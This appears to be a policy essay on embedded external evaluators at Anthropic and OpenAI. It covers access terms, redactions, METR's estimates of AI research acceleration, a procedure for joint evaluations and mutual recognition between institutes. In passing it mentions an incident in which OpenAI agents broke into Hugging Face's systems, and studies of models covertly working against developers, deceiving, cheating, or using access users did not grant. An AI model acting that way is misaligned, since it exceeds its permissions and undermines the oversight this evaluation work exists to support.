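Until recently, outside testers mostly tested models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught incidents like the one in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Some of the worst risks may come from models that a company uses only internally. Others depend on whether the company's monitoring works, which no test of the finished model can measure.

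In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had started giving a team from METR "employee-like access". Under the terms in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), METR publishes its own assessments, and Anthropic can't veto them but can require redactions in categories agreed in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

A month later, OpenAI named four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table draws on the assessors' announcements and on the extracts collected in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

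| Assessor | What it examines | Notable terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests catch deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks from early December; no payment |
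| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly advises OpenAI's researchers; publishes some findings |

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised employee-like access in September. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access isn't comparable. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before they discuss anything substantial. An employee with a concern would therefore have to let the company know first, which some won't do. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people,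 and that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet.

Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. This is a strict condition, because interviews are most useful for learning things that aren't written down. Apollo can still report that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how that limits its conclusions.

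Transluce will test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish results about such models. The full findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce therefore couldn't tell the public if the internal model deceived people more than the released ones, although internal models were one of the main reasons for putting evaluators inside companies. OpenAI must also approve Transluce's staff. Transluce plans to publish which access requests OpenAI granted or declined, and to record its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. If every embedded team used the same standard, readers could at least compare their working conditions.

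How to fund this work is also unsettled. METR and Transluce take no payment for it, but few organisations can afford that for long. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, while saying that pooled or government funding would be better. Mowshowitz cites press reports that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and thinks Goodfire's role looks more like contract work than assessment. Goodfire may still make OpenAI's models safer, but a model report shouldn't count its work as independent evidence.

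Because METR now has people at both companies, it could become the first team to ask rival developers the same question with similar access, though so far it has asked them different questions.

### What METR could publish about Anthropic

METR's first big assessment from inside Anthropic was about the speed of AI research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff there from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They held about fifteen interviews and saw internal data on training, computing power, staff numbers, and unreleased models' benchmark scores.

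| What METR estimated | Best estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of improvement on well-specified tasks, compared with March 2024 to October 2025 | About 2 times | 1.3 to 3 times |
| Growth in Anthropic's capability index since October 2025, compared with earlier growth | 1.9 times | 1.5 to 2.8 times (95% interval) |
| The same comparison, with models from all developers included | 1.4 times | Not given |
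| Share of the current acceleration due to AI | Perhaps 80% | "Substantially uncertain" |

At 1.9 times the old rate, a year brings about 23 months of progress at the earlier pace. At 1.4 times, it brings about 17 months. METR suggests that the figures may differ because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative for them. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. This is a respectable reason. Details of how one company doubled its rate of progress would be very useful to its rivals, and someone worried about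 the speed of AI development should be glad that Anthropic isn't publishing them.

METR made good use of its right to disclose the redactions by publishing a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but they can't check how METR interpreted it. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about how to combine it. A second team ought to examine evidence like this.

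An earlier case shows how much a private version can add. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research by a large factor, but less than 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, where Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. "Less than 2" was accurate, but most readers would have taken it to mean well below 2, and the difference mattered because of Anthropic's safety policy. After reading the private report, METR considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold in July (METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026)). It still agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk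 from those models was low.

Reviewers' formal publication rights are a poor guide to how much gets published. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had weaker rights for a smaller review in October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review but redacted nothing. But the three reviewers had seen only the internal risk report, while the November team had seen the data behind the company's research. As evaluators get deeper access, they will probably find more that they can't publish.

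Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, doubts that standards can rest on judgements like these. Cotra argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that the science does not yet support talk of "verifying" and "auditing", because companies don't make standardised claims that an auditor could confirm or refute, and there is no settled method for measuring whether a model would try to escape human control. Mowshowitz, who is more accepting of the redactions, argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that a redacted report is worth having if the alternative is no report, though Congress should ask to see the rest.

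I think both are right about different things. METR's conclusion is useful to a government deciding whether to worry, even without the evidence, but it isn't much use to someone writing a documentation standard, who needs a method that another evaluator could apply at another company. A second body with permission to read the full version could help by publishing a specific statement about whether the hidden evidence supports the conclusion, much as outside bodies can vouch for sensitive details under STREAM, the reporting standard for chemical and biological tests.

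### A procedure for a joint exercise

Suppose three developers, two government institutes and a university group want to know how often each developer's best released agent uses access its user didn't grant. The table lists what each participant can contribute and what might go wrong.

| Step | Developers bring | Academics bring | Governments bring | What could compromise them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
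| Agree on the question | Knowledge of recent incidents | Definitions and earlier research | A decision that depends on the answer | Developers avoid a known weakness; academics prefer a publishable topic; ministers want good news |
| Set the access terms | Models, logs, secure offices | Knowledge of what a study needs | Legal powers, where they exist | Developers choose friendly testers; testers fear losing access |
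| Write the protocol | Settings that suit their models | Statistics and published methods | Languages, threat information, hidden tasks | Developers train on similar tasks; academics favour their own benchmark |
| Run it separately | Engineers to repair faults | One independent team | Two more independent teams | Developers supply a special version; teams see each other's scores too early |
| Reconcile the results | Explanations of odd behaviour | Rescoring and analysis | A neutral chair | Everyone prefers a quick average; governments protect national companies |
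| Publish | A check for real secrets | Full methods | Readers cleared to check redactions | Developers delay or over-redact; governments avoid a diplomatic row |

The question should be narrow enough that everyone would recognise the answer. "Are these agents safe?" is too broad and would lead to months of meetings. The group should also decide at this stage what counts as permission, because an agent that reads a file in a shared folder breaks the rules under some definitions but not others.

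Next, all three developers should sign the same access terms before anyone sees a result. The terms should cover the model version, the safeguards, the logs, who pays, and what happens if a company withdraws. A developer may screen testers for security risks and conflicts of interest, but should have to explain any rejection. If one company allows testers to read the agent's reasoning and another doesn't, the group should leave the reasoning out of the main comparison and report what it shows separately.

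The protocol can follow the practices described earlier for prompts, budgets and graders. A joint exercise also needs a short trial in which every team runs the same ten tasks on an old model. This takes little effort and can reveal that a team has misconfigured its tools. The baseline runs served this purpose in the Network's third exercise.

For the main runs, the teams should work separately and submit their results to the chair before seeing anyone else's. A team that gets 54% will look much harder for mistakes if it knows that the first team got 62%.

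Those two scores make a good example of reconciliation. Suppose both teams ran the same 200 tasks ten times each. By the usual formula for separate sets of questions, the standard error of the gap would be about 4.9 points, and the teams might put the 8-point difference down to luck. But the tasks were identical, so the only luck is in how each attempt turned out. If each task has a success rate *p*, the standard error of one team's score is

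√(average of *p*(1 − *p*) / (tasks × attempts))

With an average of 0.12, that comes to √(0.12 / 2,000), or about 0.8 points, and the standard error of the gap is about 1.1 points. A gap of 8 points is far too large to be due to chance, so the two procedures must differ in some way.

If two teams test the same model and get 62% and 54%, they can narrow down the cause by swapping transcripts. If the first team's grader gives the second team's transcripts 59% instead of 54%, grading accounts for 5 of the 8 points. The remaining 3 come from how the teams ran the agents, so the teams would then compare temperatures, tools and software versions, and rerun a few tasks with one setting changed at a time. Averaging the two scores to 58% would have hidden a faulty grader. If the teams can't find the cause, they should publish both numbers and say so.

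The participants should agree on publication rights at the start, before anyone knows whose results will be unfavorable. Developers need time, perhaps 30 days, to fix dangerous weaknesses and remove real secrets, but they should not be able to veto publication. The published version should state what each party asked to remove and whether the testers think the conclusions depend on it. In ISED's guidance, the Canadian institute says evaluators should also disclose their relationship with the developer. In a joint exercise, this means a separate statement for each team.

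### Accepting another country's result

Under mutual recognition, one country's institute would accept another's test instead of repeating it. If five institutes each spend six staff-weeks testing each of ten models, they use 300 staff-weeks. If one institute tests all ten and the other four each recheck one model, the total falls to 84. A developer would also deal with one set of testers and one set of paperwork instead of five.

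Since 1981, countries in the OECD's system have accepted each other's chemical safety data if the laboratory followed agreed test guidelines and rules of good practice, and national inspectors check that it did. Each country still makes its own decisions, so two can look at the same study and disagree about whether to ban the chemical. AI institutes would do well to copy this system. California and the EU could share a measurement even though they define serious risk differently and so couldn't share a conclusion.

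The AI institutes have only part of what such a system needs. The Network's guidance covers automated tests of capability but not safeguards, and it doesn't oblige members to accept each other's results. There are no inspectors, and there is no regular test of competence in which every institute has to get the right answer on a reference model, though the third exercise was a start for the three teams that ran its cybersecurity tests. The institutes also need a way to confirm that they tested the same version, because a model with its filters removed for British testers differs from the product Europeans use.

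The closest thing to recognition so far may be the work of the British and American institutes in late 2024, when they tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release and published joint reports. They ran separate but complementary tests, so each relied to some extent on the other's work. But both institutes tested each model, and neither agreed to accept the other's tests in place of its own in future.

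Access is the hardest condition to meet. The British and American institutes test unreleased models through voluntary agreements, and a company that disliked a result could refuse next time. The EU's AI Office has had the power to demand access since August 2026. If it has to defend a fine in court, the company could object to evidence that a foreign institute obtained under a private contract. Sharing in the other direction is also difficult, because the AI Office must protect the confidentiality of information it forces developers to disclose.

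Each side could still accept some of the other's work. A developer could ask the British institute for permission to include the institute's full results, the protocol and a sample of the logs in the safety model report it sends to the AI Office. The AI Office could then rerun a tenth of the tasks. If the scores matched within the expected error, it could rely on the rest of the results and spend its staff time on the safeguards in the European version of the product, which the British institute wouldn't have tested.
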